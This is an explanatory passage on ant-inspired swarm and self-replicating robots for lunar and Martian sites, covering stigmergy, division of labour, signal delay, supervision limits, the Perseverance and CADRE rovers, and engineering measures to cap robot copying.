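Robots can also sort material by stigmergy. *Collective Manipulation and Construction* (Parker, 2015) describes a scheme by Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in which robots respond to the density of nearby objects and the type they are carrying. The robots sort scattered objects of two types into separate clusters without needing a map or exchanging messages. Robots at a lunar site might use a similar rule to separate rocks from fine soil.

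The small ant *Temnothorax albipennis* nests in flat cracks in rock and builds a ring-shaped wall around its brood. The workers push grains outwards until something stops them. In the textbook model, the distance from the brood and the presence of other grains both affect where an ant drops its load. Invernizzi and Ruxton (2021) reproduced this model to re-examine it.

In 2003, Chris Parker, Hong Zhang and Ronald Kube adapted this "blind bulldozing" for clearing a site with robots. A robot drives forward, pushing loose material ahead of it, until the resistance exceeds a set force. It then turns and pushes in another direction. The robots need no map and no contact with one another, because each can detect where to stop from the material at the edge.

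A short calculation shows how the set force limits the size of the clearing. Suppose the robots remove a layer of soil of depth h from a circle of radius R and leave all of it at the edge. The soil has a volume of πR²h and the edge is 2πR long, so the soil on each metre of edge is

πR²h / 2πR = Rh/2

If the robots clear a layer of soil 10 centimetres deep, each metre of the bank at the clearing's edge holds half a cubic metre of soil at a radius of 10 metres and one cubic metre at 20 metres. The bank therefore becomes harder to push as the clearing widens, until the robots can no longer move it. Engineers could enlarge the clearing by raising the force at which the robots turn back.

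This would produce an open area with a bank around it, roughly the shape of a landing pad with a berm. The robots would still have to level and compact the ground. The set force also can't exceed a robot's traction, which is low in lunar gravity.

A habitat has to match its design more closely than a pile or a clearing does. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes software that turns a person's design for a structure into rules for small climbing robots called TERMES. Each robot follows one-way routes over the structure and adds a block only where the heights of the neighbouring stacks allow it. The rules guarantee that the robots will build the specified structure, but don't determine which robot places which block.

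National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision* describes a demonstration in which three of these robots built a staircase four foam blocks high. The robots coordinated using only their onboard sensors and the structure itself. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, a robot has no information about which others are working, and if one breaks, the rest continue.

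TERMES is less like a termite colony than it first appears. No central controller directs the robots on site, but they follow a plan that a person chose and a computer converted into rules beforehand. Radhika Nagpal, who led the project, suggested in *Self-organizing robots* (2014) that the best system might be "something in between" central and decentralised control. The article also warns that in remote places the failure of a central controller could stop everything.

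The latest robots from Harvard leave trails, which the TERMES robots did not. In *Robotectonics*, Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2026) put small wheeled robots in a 67 by 56 centimetre arena with 200 plastic cylinders along its edges. The robots carried the cylinders with magnets and steered by spots of light on the floor, which stood in for scent. Each robot added light wherever it went, and half of the light faded in about 35 seconds. Robots that followed the light to its brightest point met there and made it brighter. They dropped their cylinders once the light was strong enough, so a pile formed where they gathered.

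Giardina and colleagues tested five levels of light-following, with five runs of up to ten minutes at each. Strong light-following produced a single compact pile, while weak light-following left the cylinders scattered. A separate comparison showed that the robots also needed the rule about when to drop a cylinder. Without it, they dropped cylinders almost at random. With the rule but no light-following, they built small piles very slowly.

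Reversing the sign of one number in the program made the same robots dismantle a wall instead of building a pile. This is convenient for experiments, but it would be dangerous in a population that had just built a habitat, because one wrong setting could make the robots dismantle it.

The trails themselves depended on central equipment. A camera above the arena tracked every robot, a computer calculated the trails and a projector drew them. If any of these had failed, all the robots would have lost the signal. A population on the Moon would need another way to leave marks, since scent would disperse in a vacuum. It could use wheel tracks, radio tags or, like the TERMES robots, the structure itself.

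Trails can also mislead the workers that follow them. Giardina and colleagues mention army ants that follow their own trail in a circle until they die of exhaustion. The researchers set their robots' steering so that a single robot could not trap itself this way and starting a pile took about five robots. Their study did not distinguish between useful and useless shapes, so it doesn't show that trails alone could produce a flat pad.

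### How labour moves to where it is needed

Biologists often explain the division of labour in a colony with response thresholds. Each worker has a threshold for each task and tends to start when the stimulus for that task, such as the smell of hungry larvae, is strong compared with the threshold. In a common version of the model, the probability that a worker acts is

p = s² / (s² + t²)

where s is the strength of the stimulus and t is the worker's threshold. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. The table compares a worker that responds readily with one that responds slowly.

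| Stimulus (s) | Probability of acting, t = 5 | Probability of acting, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

At a stimulus of 10, the ready worker does most of the work and the slow one looks idle. If the ready workers disappear, the job goes undone, the stimulus rises, and the slow workers start doing it. The colony recovers without a manager to notice the loss or choose replacements.

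The same rule could work for robots, but they would respond late. Suppose that a site has ten robots with a threshold of 5 and ten with a threshold of 20, that s measures the soil waiting for removal, and that eight working robots are enough to stop it from increasing. With all 20 robots available, an average of eight will be working when s is about 7.3. If the ten with the lower threshold break down, s will grow to 40, more than five times as much, before an average of eight of the remaining ten are working.

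A central computer could send in the reserve robots as soon as it detected the breakdowns. A threshold system would still be useful if that computer failed, or for jobs too minor to manage centrally. Engineers could set very low thresholds for urgent tasks, such as repairing a pressure leak, so that the robots would respond to a small stimulus.

Fire ants replace lost labour quickly. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) let groups of 30 ants dig in wet glass beads for three hours. After a rest of at least twelve hours, they removed the five busiest ants from each group and let the other 25 dig for another three hours. The tunnels grew by 0.58 millimetres per ant in the first session and 0.67 in the second, or about 17 millimetres in total each time. The five busiest ants in the second session accounted for 74 per cent of the sightings in the tunnel, up from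 about 10 per cent for the same ants in the first.

This fits the threshold model but doesn't confirm it, because Aguilar and colleagues did not measure thresholds. They attribute the change to lighter traffic in the tunnel, which idle ants could enter more easily once the busiest ants were gone. The averages also come from only three colonies.

Thresholds can shift work only among machines that can do it. Most ant workers can dig, carry and feed larvae, though some species have large soldiers with narrower roles. Chirikjian's general-purpose robots could share work this way, but the specialised robots of the 1980 factory mostly could not.

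### When extra workers get in the way

A population can also have too many workers in one place. In the main digging experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, which lasted 48 hours, 30 per cent of the ants did 70 per cent of the work, according to Georgia Tech's *More Workers Working Might Not Get More Work Done*. The tunnels were barely wide enough for two ants to pass, and idle ants kept them clear by staying out.

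A computer model helps to explain why. Two ants entering side by side can meet two coming out, blocking all four, and the jam may never clear unless some of them turn back. The researchers also built digging robots, which worked well in groups of three but jammed when a fourth joined.

Physicist Daniel Goldman's team tested three digging strategies with four robots. "Eager" robots always went straight in, and they jammed. "Reversal" robots turned back when they met a delay, which prevented jams but wasn't the fastest way to dig. "Lazy" robots rested more and used the least energy. Goldman suggested that similar rules could help robots dig shelters quickly on Mars without knowing everything the others were doing.

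In another of the group's models, only the first ant to enter an empty tunnel completes a load, and those behind it have to turn round before it can leave. If the tunnel is 20 steps long and an ant needs one unit of time for each step and one to turn round, the model's formula gives about 63 units of time per load when an ant enters every 20 units, about 55 when one enters every seven, and 83 when one enters every two. Digging therefore gets faster as ants enter more often, up to a point, and then gets slower.

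Later robots adjusted their own effort. In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025), robots learned when to give up digging and when to rest. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025), Aina, Bagheri and Goldman used a similar rule, which made a robot more likely to re-enter the tunnel after a successful trip and less likely after a failed one. They placed a dead robot across the middle of a three-metre tunnel and gave three working robots 30 minutes to dig.

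The working robots couldn't see or identify the dead one. Each kept a record of where it had bumped into other robots, and repeated collisions in one place suggested that something there wasn't moving. A robot heading home then pushed the obstacle, which tended to move it towards the exit. Robots without this method sometimes pushed the dead one further in. Robots using the method collected nearly twice as many pellets and, in two of three trials, left the dead robot where it was less in the way.

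With only three trials of each method, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Aina and colleagues also expect the method to struggle with larger groups, or when the dead robot lies at the end of the tunnel, where there is nowhere to push it. Still, a broken haulage robot could also block a narrow route, and worker robots that cleared it themselves wouldn't have to wait for a repair robot.

Robots can also be inefficient when they work together to push something heavy. Parker describes an experiment by Kube and Zhang in which five robots found a lighted box and pushed it together without a leader. Each robot could detect when the group had stopped making progress and change its behaviour. In *Cooperative transport by ants and robots*, Kube and Bonabeau write that ants do something similar with large prey, shifting their positions until it moves. They concede that their own robots may not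 look very efficient.

Crowding affects how large a population should become. The seed described earlier, with a one-year doubling time and a ten-year deadline, completes about 543 unit-years of site work if any number of units can work together. If the site has room for only 50 units at once, copying should stop after about 5.6 years, when there are 50 units, and they will complete about 218 unit-years by the deadline. Further copying would provide spares but wouldn't speed up the work unless the planners opened another route or a second site.

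The round lunar factory would face the same problem at its entrances as it grew. Robots have more room to pass each other on an open site than in an ant tunnel, so the limit of three wouldn't apply there. But before building thousands of haulage robots, planners would need to find out how many each entrance could handle.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Ants cooperate because of how they evolved, and robots would not share that history. A worker that raises the queen's offspring passes on its own genes indirectly, because it is related to them. William Hamilton expressed the general condition for such help to evolve as

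rb > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, with both measured in offspring. A digging robot needs no relatives to benefit from its work. It digs because engineers programmed it to, and it would dig just as well beside robots from another manufacturer if their programs were compatible.

Kinship also leads to conflict. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, so in many species a worker that has never mated can still produce sons. If the queen has mated with one male, a worker is related by 1/2 to its own sons, by 3/8 to the sons of other workers and by 1/4 to the queen's sons. If the queen has mated with k males in equal shares, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is

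1/8 + 1/(4k)

When a queen has two mates, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4, the same as to the queen's sons. With more mates it is lower, so workers benefit genetically from destroying one another's eggs, which biologists call policing. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers remove most worker-laid eggs. Policing also occurs in some ants whose queens mate only once, probably because workers that lay eggs do less for the colony.

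Fire ant workers are therefore sterile and serve the colony, but this is not true of every ant species. Robots could fit this description exactly, because a paving robot without factory tools cannot make another paving robot. It also would not benefit from making one unless copying errors produced lines of machines that copied themselves faster than others and selection began to act on them.

Ants also don't make their own materials, and nothing in a colony corresponds to smelting metal or making chips. An ant grows by eating plants, fungi or other animals, which have already produced the proteins and fats it needs. Leafcutter ants farm the fungus they eat, but they feed it leaves from trees. A colony therefore has very low material closure and depends on a living environment that neither the Moon nor Mars provides.

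Robots preparing a site must also meet a specification and a deadline, which ant colonies don't have. A landing pad has to be level, in the right place and ready by a certain date. Natural selection favours colonies that leave more descendants, and a fire ant nest can take many shapes as long as the ants survive in it. Resting saves a group of ants energy, but it could make a robot population miss its deadline.

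A robot that follows local rules also has little information about the site as a whole. A digging robot can stop when the bank in front of it becomes too heavy, but the bank does not show whether the propellant tanks are full or the habitat holds pressure. A person or a computer with data from every system would have to decide whether the site was ready for a crew.

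## Who directs the robots

People could make every decision at a robot site, down to each arm movement, or set a goal and leave the rest to the machines. NASA's 1980 team kept both possibilities open for its lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle describe four arrangements: workers on Earth could run the factory directly, they could supervise a computer that did the routine work, the computer could run everything, or people could move in and help the factory grow.

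Three terms describe how much people decide:

- In teleoperation, a person watches through a robot's cameras and controls each movement.
- In supervised autonomy, a person chooses the task and its limits. The robot works out the movements, and it stops or calls for help when it can't continue.
- In full autonomy, people set a goal in advance. The machines choose the tasks, their order and the movements, and they deal with failures themselves.

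People can still direct a fully autonomous robot population, meaning they can set, change and stop what it does, including its copying. But they would rarely use this ability, so they might not notice for months that it had stopped working.

### What the signal delay rules out

The Moon is 384,000 kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way. A rover moving at one metre per second would travel 2.6 metres between its camera recording a hazard and a stop command arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly. Operators can cope by driving slowly or by moving a short distance and waiting. Soviet drivers on Earth steered the Lunokhod 2 rover across 39 kilometres of the Moon in 1973. But the delay rules out work that needs a faster reaction, such as catching a part as it slips, easing a shaft into a tight bearing by feel, or stopping a drill before a jam breaks it.

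Mars is too far away for teleoperation from Earth. Its average distance is 225 million kilometres, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and a signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel that far. On 10 December 2025, when the planets were further apart and a signal took about 20 minutes, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, the rover would have gone about another 66 metres before a picture of a hazard could reach Earth and a command to stop could come back.

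The delay also adds up when people approve a job step by step. A hundred approvals, one after another, would add about four minutes to a job on the Moon and almost 42 hours to one on Mars. Robots on Mars therefore have to steer, dig and assemble parts without step-by-step help. If a habitat leaks, valves at the site have to close before anyone on Earth knows.

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun, which disrupts radio signals. NASA usually stops sending commands for around two weeks, because a garbled command could be worse than none. IFLScience reported that Perseverance stayed parked for about a month around the January 2026 passage. A site that runs unattended for 26 months would go through one of these gaps, so the whole robot population must be able to keep working or pause safely for several weeks.

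Lunar sites can lose contact too. From the Moon's south pole, where NASA plans its base, Earth is below the horizon for about half of each month, so controllers would need relay satellites to stay in contact.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Even without a delay, people would run short of attention. Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can supervise the fan-out. Suppose that a robot can work alone for a time A and that each intervention takes a time H. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can help A/H others, so

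fan-out = A/H + 1

If robots can work alone for 8 hours and each intervention takes 10 minutes, one person can supervise 480/10 + 1 = 49 robots, a number called the fan-out. In Ellery's lunar example, machines copy themselves for 13 generations and reach a population of 1.59 million. They would need about 32,500 supervisors at any one time. Covering every hour of the week would take about 137,000 employees working 40 hours each.

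The real numbers would be higher, because a supervisor with 49 robots has no spare time. If two robots need help at once, one has to wait, and the supervisor can't catch up later. On Mars, a supervisor could help other robots while signals travelled, but a robot that needed help would stand idle for an average of 25 minutes per exchange.

The number of robots one person can supervise matters much less for a small population. Ellery and Muscatello's Mars seed would double three times and become eight rovers. By the same figures, one person could supervise all eight, along with 41 drilling and haulage robots. The baseline plan of Metzger and colleagues ends with 100,000 humanoid robots on the Moon, and they would need about 2,000 supervisors at a time.

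Shubov proposes a "guided" self-replicating factory run by people, because he thinks full autonomy may take far longer to achieve. He expects people at many computers on Earth to operate a plant on the Moon. On Mars, a growing team of astronauts would run the factory as it expanded. If the seed needed ten operators and the number of robots per operator stayed the same, ten doublings would require 10,240 people. That might be affordable on Earth, but every extra operator on Mars needs a seat on a rocket, air and somewhere to live. A factory that needs astronauts to run it also can't prepare the site before they arrive, so Shubov's plan is better suited to expanding an existing colony.

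Kanjumba (2026) similarly argues, in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, that a lunar operation needing people to watch it constantly from Earth will not easily grow into a market.

### Setting goals and limits

For 100 supervisors to cover 1.59 million robots, each robot would have to run for 111 days between ten-minute interventions. The alternative is for supervisors to direct groups instead of individual robots. A supervisor might tell a group to level a circle 50 metres across by a certain date, using no more than 30 robots and staying at least 200 metres from the reactor. Software would then divide the work among the robots.

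The limits matter more under this arrangement because nobody reviews each movement. A group told only to collect loose soil as quickly as possible might take it from the bank that protects the habitat.

The Perseverance rover provides the best evidence of how robots are directed on another planet. For more than two years after it landed, people on Earth set the time of every activity in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). If the rover finished a job early, it waited until the next one was due. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) puts the idle time under this method at up to 28 per cent.

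Since October 2023, software on the rover has arranged its schedule. People still choose the activities, but the software reschedules them when the temperature, battery charge or length of a job differs from the forecast. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the software had run for more than 700 Martian days on just over 400 plans from Earth, or about 1.75 Martian days per plan. It revised the schedule 16 times a day on average. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent.

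JPL began developing the planner in 2016, started its main test campaign in October 2021 and put it to use two years later. The planner manages one rover of a well-understood design, whereas the 1980 factory would need something similar for mining, paving, casting and assembly.

Perseverance also does most of its own steering. It has covered more than 90 per cent of its 45 kilometres with a system that photographs the ground, maps the hazards and chooses a path while the rover moves (Cowing, 2026, *Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*). Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5 per cent of its driving. Planners on Earth normally select Perseverance's waypoints, and the software steers between them.

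### AI models that plan for robots

In December 2025 an AI model selected the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. JPL engineers gave Anthropic's Claude orbital images, slope data and information from years of rover driving. The model identified rocks and sand ripples, built a route out of ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised its draft. It wrote the route in the programming language JPL uses for its rovers. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, the first AI-planned drives on another planet.

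JPL's article says the model created the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, for example, ground pictures showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital pictures the model had used, so the engineers adjusted the route. They also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover's own software still steered around obstacles.

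The AI model did most of one planning job, on Earth, while people kept the power to approve or change the result. The two drives are about 1 per cent of the distance Perseverance has covered. The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route, which would roughly double the number of drives each planner could prepare. The method would not change how long the rover can run without a new plan.

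JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows planners why the rover chose one path over others. Engineers can study one rover's choices this way, but in a large population they could only sample the robots' choices or review cases where something had gone wrong.

Construction is harder than driving because robots have to handle objects that slip, bend and jam. Many developers now use robot foundation models for such work. These are neural networks trained on recordings of many robots and tasks, and they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A single model can fold clothes, sort parts and pack boxes, so a site might need fewer separate programs.

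The success rate a robot needs depends on how many jobs it must do without help. If it starts a new job every ten minutes, it can fail only once in 48 jobs to average eight hours between interventions, which requires a success rate of about 98 per cent. In 26 months it would do about 114,000 jobs, and to get through that period without help it would have to correct every failure itself.

Noticing a failure and trying again can improve these figures more than doing each job slightly better. If a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time and can always detect a failure and repeat the job, it fails twice in a row on one job in 400, or about every three days. If it can try a third time, it needs help on about one job in 8,000, or every eight weeks. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the failure does no damage. A robot that drops a lamp can pick up another, but one that misunderstands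 how the lamp fits will probably fail every time.

### Central, hierarchical and distributed control

A population needs a way to divide work among its robots. Under central control, one computer directs every robot. Under hierarchical control, a main computer directs other computers, each of which directs a group of robots. Under distributed control, each robot chooses its own tasks using information it detects or receives from other robots. One kind of distributed control is stigmergy, in which robots respond to changes in their surroundings, as ants do.

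| Control | A machine fails | A link fails | An instruction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Losing a robot costs only its work. Losing the computer stops the site. | The robot finishes its last task and waits. | Every robot may follow it, but people can correct it in one place. |
| Hierarchical | Losing a group's computer stops that group. The others can work to their last schedule. | The group carries on until its output no longer matches what the others need. | It spreads to everything below the computer that issued it. |
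| Distributed | The other robots carry on. | Two robots may do the same job or block each other. | A bad rule may be in every robot, and people have to reach them all to correct it. |

The 1980 factory would use hierarchical control, but its sectors would need enough independence to keep working if the central computer failed.

NASA's Starling satellites have used a form of distributed control in Earth orbit. Each satellite builds the same picture of the situation and calculates a plan for the whole group. Because they start from the same data, they should reach the same plan. Rabideau and colleagues rejected this method for rovers on the Moon, where the terrain and disturbed soil can interfere with radio signals. If two rovers had different data, they could calculate conflicting plans, and engineers would struggle to trace the cause.

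### NASA's CADRE rovers

Rabideau and colleagues designed their system for CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), a mission in which three small rovers and a base station will explore a patch of the Moon for about two weeks. According to Kanjumba, this will be the first time NASA has operated several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous system.

To have an area mapped, people on Earth will send only its boundary. The software divides the unknown part into as many pieces as there are rovers. Each rover drives to the edge of the ground already mapped, takes pictures and marks what lies beyond as passable or blocked. One of the four machines, acting as leader, merges the maps and redraws the pieces as the unknown area shrinks.

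Any of the four machines can lead. Every ten seconds, a procedure that runs across all of them picks one machine to appoint the leader. That machine appoints whichever is furthest from its temperature and battery limits, but keeps the existing leader unless conditions have changed a lot. Another machine, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's data. If the leader fails, the group is idle for at most ten seconds before a new leader starts to plan.

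The leader plans every machine's tasks, but each machine checks its own condition before it starts one. A leader with old data might direct a rover to drive when the rover's battery is too low, and the rover would not start. This check makes late messages fairly harmless when the rovers work separately.

Communication problems matter more when the rovers drive in formation to survey the ground with radar. If one rover fails to keep its place, the leader has to tell the others to stop, and they keep driving until the message arrives. Rabideau and colleagues shortened that message to a single task number to give it the best chance of getting through. They suspect no design can remove the problem entirely.

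In the extreme case, where any message may be lost, a proof shows that no exchange of messages can guarantee coordinated action. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals must attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. Whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, so that general must be willing to attack either way. The plan therefore has to work without the last message. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. Retries can only make failure less likely.

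Two simple measures give people some control over a group of rovers that plans for itself. A timer that the planning software can't control shuts the rovers down after 25 minutes of work in every half-hour cycle. People can also exclude a rover from an experiment.

All the tests so far have been on Earth. Working copies of the rovers explored outdoor plots of up to 22 by 13 metres, some crowded with rocks, and the team changed the leader partway through experiments. The rovers that will fly ran the software for more than nine hours in a clean room but did not drive. The results support the method for four machines. A single leader of 1.59 million machines would receive about 159,000 updates a second if each reported every ten seconds, so a large population would need many groups, each with its own leader.

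CADRE has not launched. NASA once gave a launch window that extended into early 2026, and in September Kanjumba still reported a launch in late 2026. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) lists the mission's lander, Intuitive Machines' IM-3, for early 2027. In August, NASA said the lander's engine still had to be fitted and test-fired. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the relay satellite due to fly with the lander should launch in March or April.

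### Faults peculiar to a copied population

A population of identical machines can fail in ways that a single rover cannot. Engineers usually guard against breakdowns with spares, which works when machines fail independently. Spares don't help with a software error, because they all have it. In January 2004 NASA's Mars rover Spirit began restarting repeatedly because its software couldn't handle the number of files in its memory. Its twin, Opportunity, landed a few days later with the same software. Engineers found the cause soon enough to protect both rovers.

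Timing can reveal a shared error. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million, so ten failures would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a software error, a dust storm or a bad batch of bearings. A shared error might also appear at the same age in each robot, such as on its hundredth day. Engineers could reduce the risk by giving some robots independently written software, though that software would have to follow the same commands.

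In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. People had to repair many of them by hand before they would start again. At an unattended site, each robot would need to be able to restore its previous software without help.

The safest way to update a population is to start with a few robots and wait, but robots running different versions may interpret the same message differently. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put new software on seven of its eight servers. A new signal triggered old code on the eighth, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A robot can likewise miss an update because it is out of range, switched off or under repair.

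If engineers update every working robot but not the stored description the factory builds from, the factory will go on building robots with the old software. Engineers could detect this by having each robot include its software version in its reports. If the number of robots with the old version rises after an update, the description is probably out of date.

Some faults occur even when every robot does its job. The lunar factory would process about 12 tonnes of soil a day if it copied itself in a year. If ten mining robots each met a target of two tonnes a day, almost eight tonnes of surplus soil would pile up at the entrances each day, until the robots could no longer get in. Each robot would report that it had met its target while the factory's output fell. Supervisors therefore need measurements of the whole site, such as finished parts per day or the area of level ground, as well as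 reports from individual robots.

Robots can also compete for materials. Suppose two assembly robots each need a motor and a bearing, and only one of each is left in the warehouse. If one robot takes the motor and the other takes the bearing, both may wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. It would show up as robots waiting for parts that the warehouse records list as taken. A simple remedy is to give a robot either everything it needs for a job or nothing.

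A shortage is harder to resolve when different goals require the same resource. Water, for example, could be made into propellant for the crew's return or used in a chemical process that the factory needs to copy itself. If each group of robots takes water whenever it can, the group nearest the supply may get most of it. The tank levels would show this, but the robots have no basis for deciding which use matters more. People have to set the priority, preferably before a shortage occurs.

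### When the crew lands

Once a crew arrives, the robots may receive commands from the astronauts as well as from Earth. NASA will face a small version of this problem on the Moon. According to Spaceflight Now's *Next-gen astronaut Moon rovers aim for deployment* (2026), the agency wants rovers for astronauts to be in place before the Artemis IV crew lands. Someone will have to decide when control passes from Earth to the astronauts, and what happens if both send a command.

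On Mars, the signal delay makes conflicts likely. Controllers on Earth might order a digging robot into an area that looked empty in a picture taken 20 minutes earlier. By the time the command arrived, almost 40 minutes after the picture, an astronaut could be working there. Conflicting commands would make robots switch back and forth between jobs or resume work that the crew has cancelled. Each command from Earth could carry an expiry time, and each job could have one person in charge. A stop command from any crew member should override all other commands, because a robot that moves at the wrong moment endangers the crew.

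The handover from Earth to the crew could follow CADRE's method for changing leaders. When a new leader takes over, each robot drops tasks it has not started, safely ends those in progress, and reports that it is ready. The new leader gives no orders until every participating robot has reported. At a Mars site, this would keep robots from carrying out old instructions from Earth after the crew took charge. However, a single robot that failed to report could delay the whole handover, so the crew would need a way to exclude it and would have to treat it as a hazard until someone found it and switched it off.

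Once the astronauts arrive, the communication delay with Earth no longer prevents teleoperation. They can steer a robot through a delicate repair that nobody on Earth could have directed. But if each astronaut could supervise 49 robots (a fan-out of 49), a crew of four could supervise at most 196, and only if they did nothing else. Any robots beyond that number would have to be switched off before the crew landed, or continue working under goals and limits that people had already set.

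## Limits on copying, and errors in copying

Once robots outnumber the people able to supervise them, they have to copy themselves under limits that people set in advance. Their copying could still go wrong in three ways. The population could make too many machines, even if every copy matched the design. It could make altered machines because of mistakes in the description or the tools. Some altered machines could also copy themselves faster than the others, so that their descendants gradually replaced the machines people designed.

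Excessive copying and faulty copying need different remedies, because perfect copying doesn't limit the population and a small population can still contain faulty machines. Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection for their lunar replicators, modelled on the air defence of British warships after the Falklands conflict. That defence has four layers, from fighter patrols to close-range guns.

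### Too many faithful copies

Their most drastic option is to let only a central plant make new machines, so that the robots it built could work but not reproduce. A plant that made its own mass in robots every year would add 13 times its mass in 13 years, whereas a population that doubled every year would grow 8,192-fold. Ellery and Eiben reject this option as impractical because it gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-replication. Losing exponential growth would matter much less at a site that needed only a few dozen robots. People could stop production by switching off the plant, and the existing robots would keep working, but a breakdown at the plant would also stop production.

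Resource denial leaves the machines able to copy themselves but makes them depend on a material that people control. For machines on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben would use salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt, the machines could not make clear glass, silicone insulation or one kind of magnet for their motors. They also could not regenerate the molten salt in which they extract metals.

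People could withhold salt to stop the copying without immediately stopping work on the site, because the machines recycle most of their salt. If each factory needs a tonne of salt to start up and Earth has sent eight tonnes, at most eight factories can work. If people send no more, those eight can keep working until leaks use up their stock.

Losing a cargo lander would have the same effect as withholding its cargo. A long shortage would also deprive the crew of spare wire and glass. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt limit would not work on Mars, where the soil contains plenty of sodium and chlorine.

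They would control a second group of materials on the Moon itself. All the tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from one mining site near the south pole. Closing it would stop production of tool steel, vacuum-tube cathodes and the magnetic material in motors. One drawback is the traffic jams that Ellery and Eiben expect around any central depot. Somebody would also have to control the depot. This limit would also be weaker on Mars, where Ellery and Muscatello's robots would collect nickel and cobalt from meteorites on the surface.

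Imported parts would be a better limit there. If Ellery and Muscatello's seed could not make chips and carried enough for seven more rovers, the population could double only three times. Freitas and Merkle describe safety guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which recommend making replicators depend on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in any natural environment. Chips meet that condition, unlike salt. Most near-term designs would import their chips anyway, so this limit would require little change to them, but it would not apply to a system that achieved full closure. Planners would also want spare chips in case a rover broke down, and every spare set would allow one more copy.

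A machine's ability to copy itself is a poor measure of danger on its own. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares a machine that makes tiny building blocks and assembles them with one that only assembles blocks from a supplier. The second machine could copy itself much more easily, but it could do nothing without its supplier.

Ellery and Eiben's other two restrictions limit what the machines can learn, rather than how many there are. Their robots would run on small neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between artificial neurons. Engineers would set the weights in advance, and the robots could not change them. But no two printed circuits are quite alike, so each needs some adjustment after manufacture, and a robot that can adjust its own weights can learn. Fixed weights would also rule out the trial-and-error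 learning that Metzger and colleagues expect of their robots.

The robots would also be able to receive messages but not send them to one another, which would stop them from pooling their computing power. Ellery and Eiben do not develop this idea, and it would limit how the robots could coordinate. NASA's CADRE rovers could not work this way, because they exchange messages to combine their maps and choose a leader. Robots that coordinate by stigmergy could, because they respond to changes in the ground. Supervisors would still need reports from each robot, so a complete ban on transmitting would make problems harder to notice.

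### A counter that runs down

A copy counter limits the number of generations without cutting off supplies. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) models one on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. A human cell loses 50 to 200 letters of DNA from a telomere each time it divides, and stops dividing after about 50 divisions.

Ellery would store the machine's description in magnetic cores and attach a tail of blank memory cells, one for each permitted generation. The machine would then copy itself in four steps:

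1. It physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter controls how many offspring it makes in this generation, normally two.
3. It builds a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own has become.
4. It copies the description into the blank memory.

A machine with no tail left cannot copy itself. Ellery prefers removing a cell to lowering a stored number because he considers a physical change more robust. The parent's tail has to shrink along with the offspring's because the parent survives copying, whereas a dividing biological cell becomes its two daughters. If only the offspring's tail shrank, the seed could keep starting new lines of machines for as long as it lasted.

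A tail of 13 cells allows 1.59 million machines if each machine makes two offspring per generation, but 20 or 21 cells are needed to reach about the same number if each makes only one.

The second counter is the weak point, because the tail limits how many generations can follow one another but not how many offspring a machine has within a generation. If the second counter stuck, a machine could go on producing offspring without shortening its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells usually switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres and so keep dividing. As a last resort, he would store in each machine a virus that disables its control circuits if it starts a third offspring. The virus could also fail, or go off by mistake.

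Allowing only one offspring per generation would make the second counter unnecessary. Ellery prefers two offspring for faster growth, but machines that work at a constant speed multiply faster by making one copy at a time, so the second counter would add risk without speeding growth.

A tail of three cells would limit Ellery and Muscatello's Mars seed to eight rovers. If one broke down beyond repair, the other seven could not build a replacement. A fourth cell would allow them to, but it would also allow the population to reach 16.

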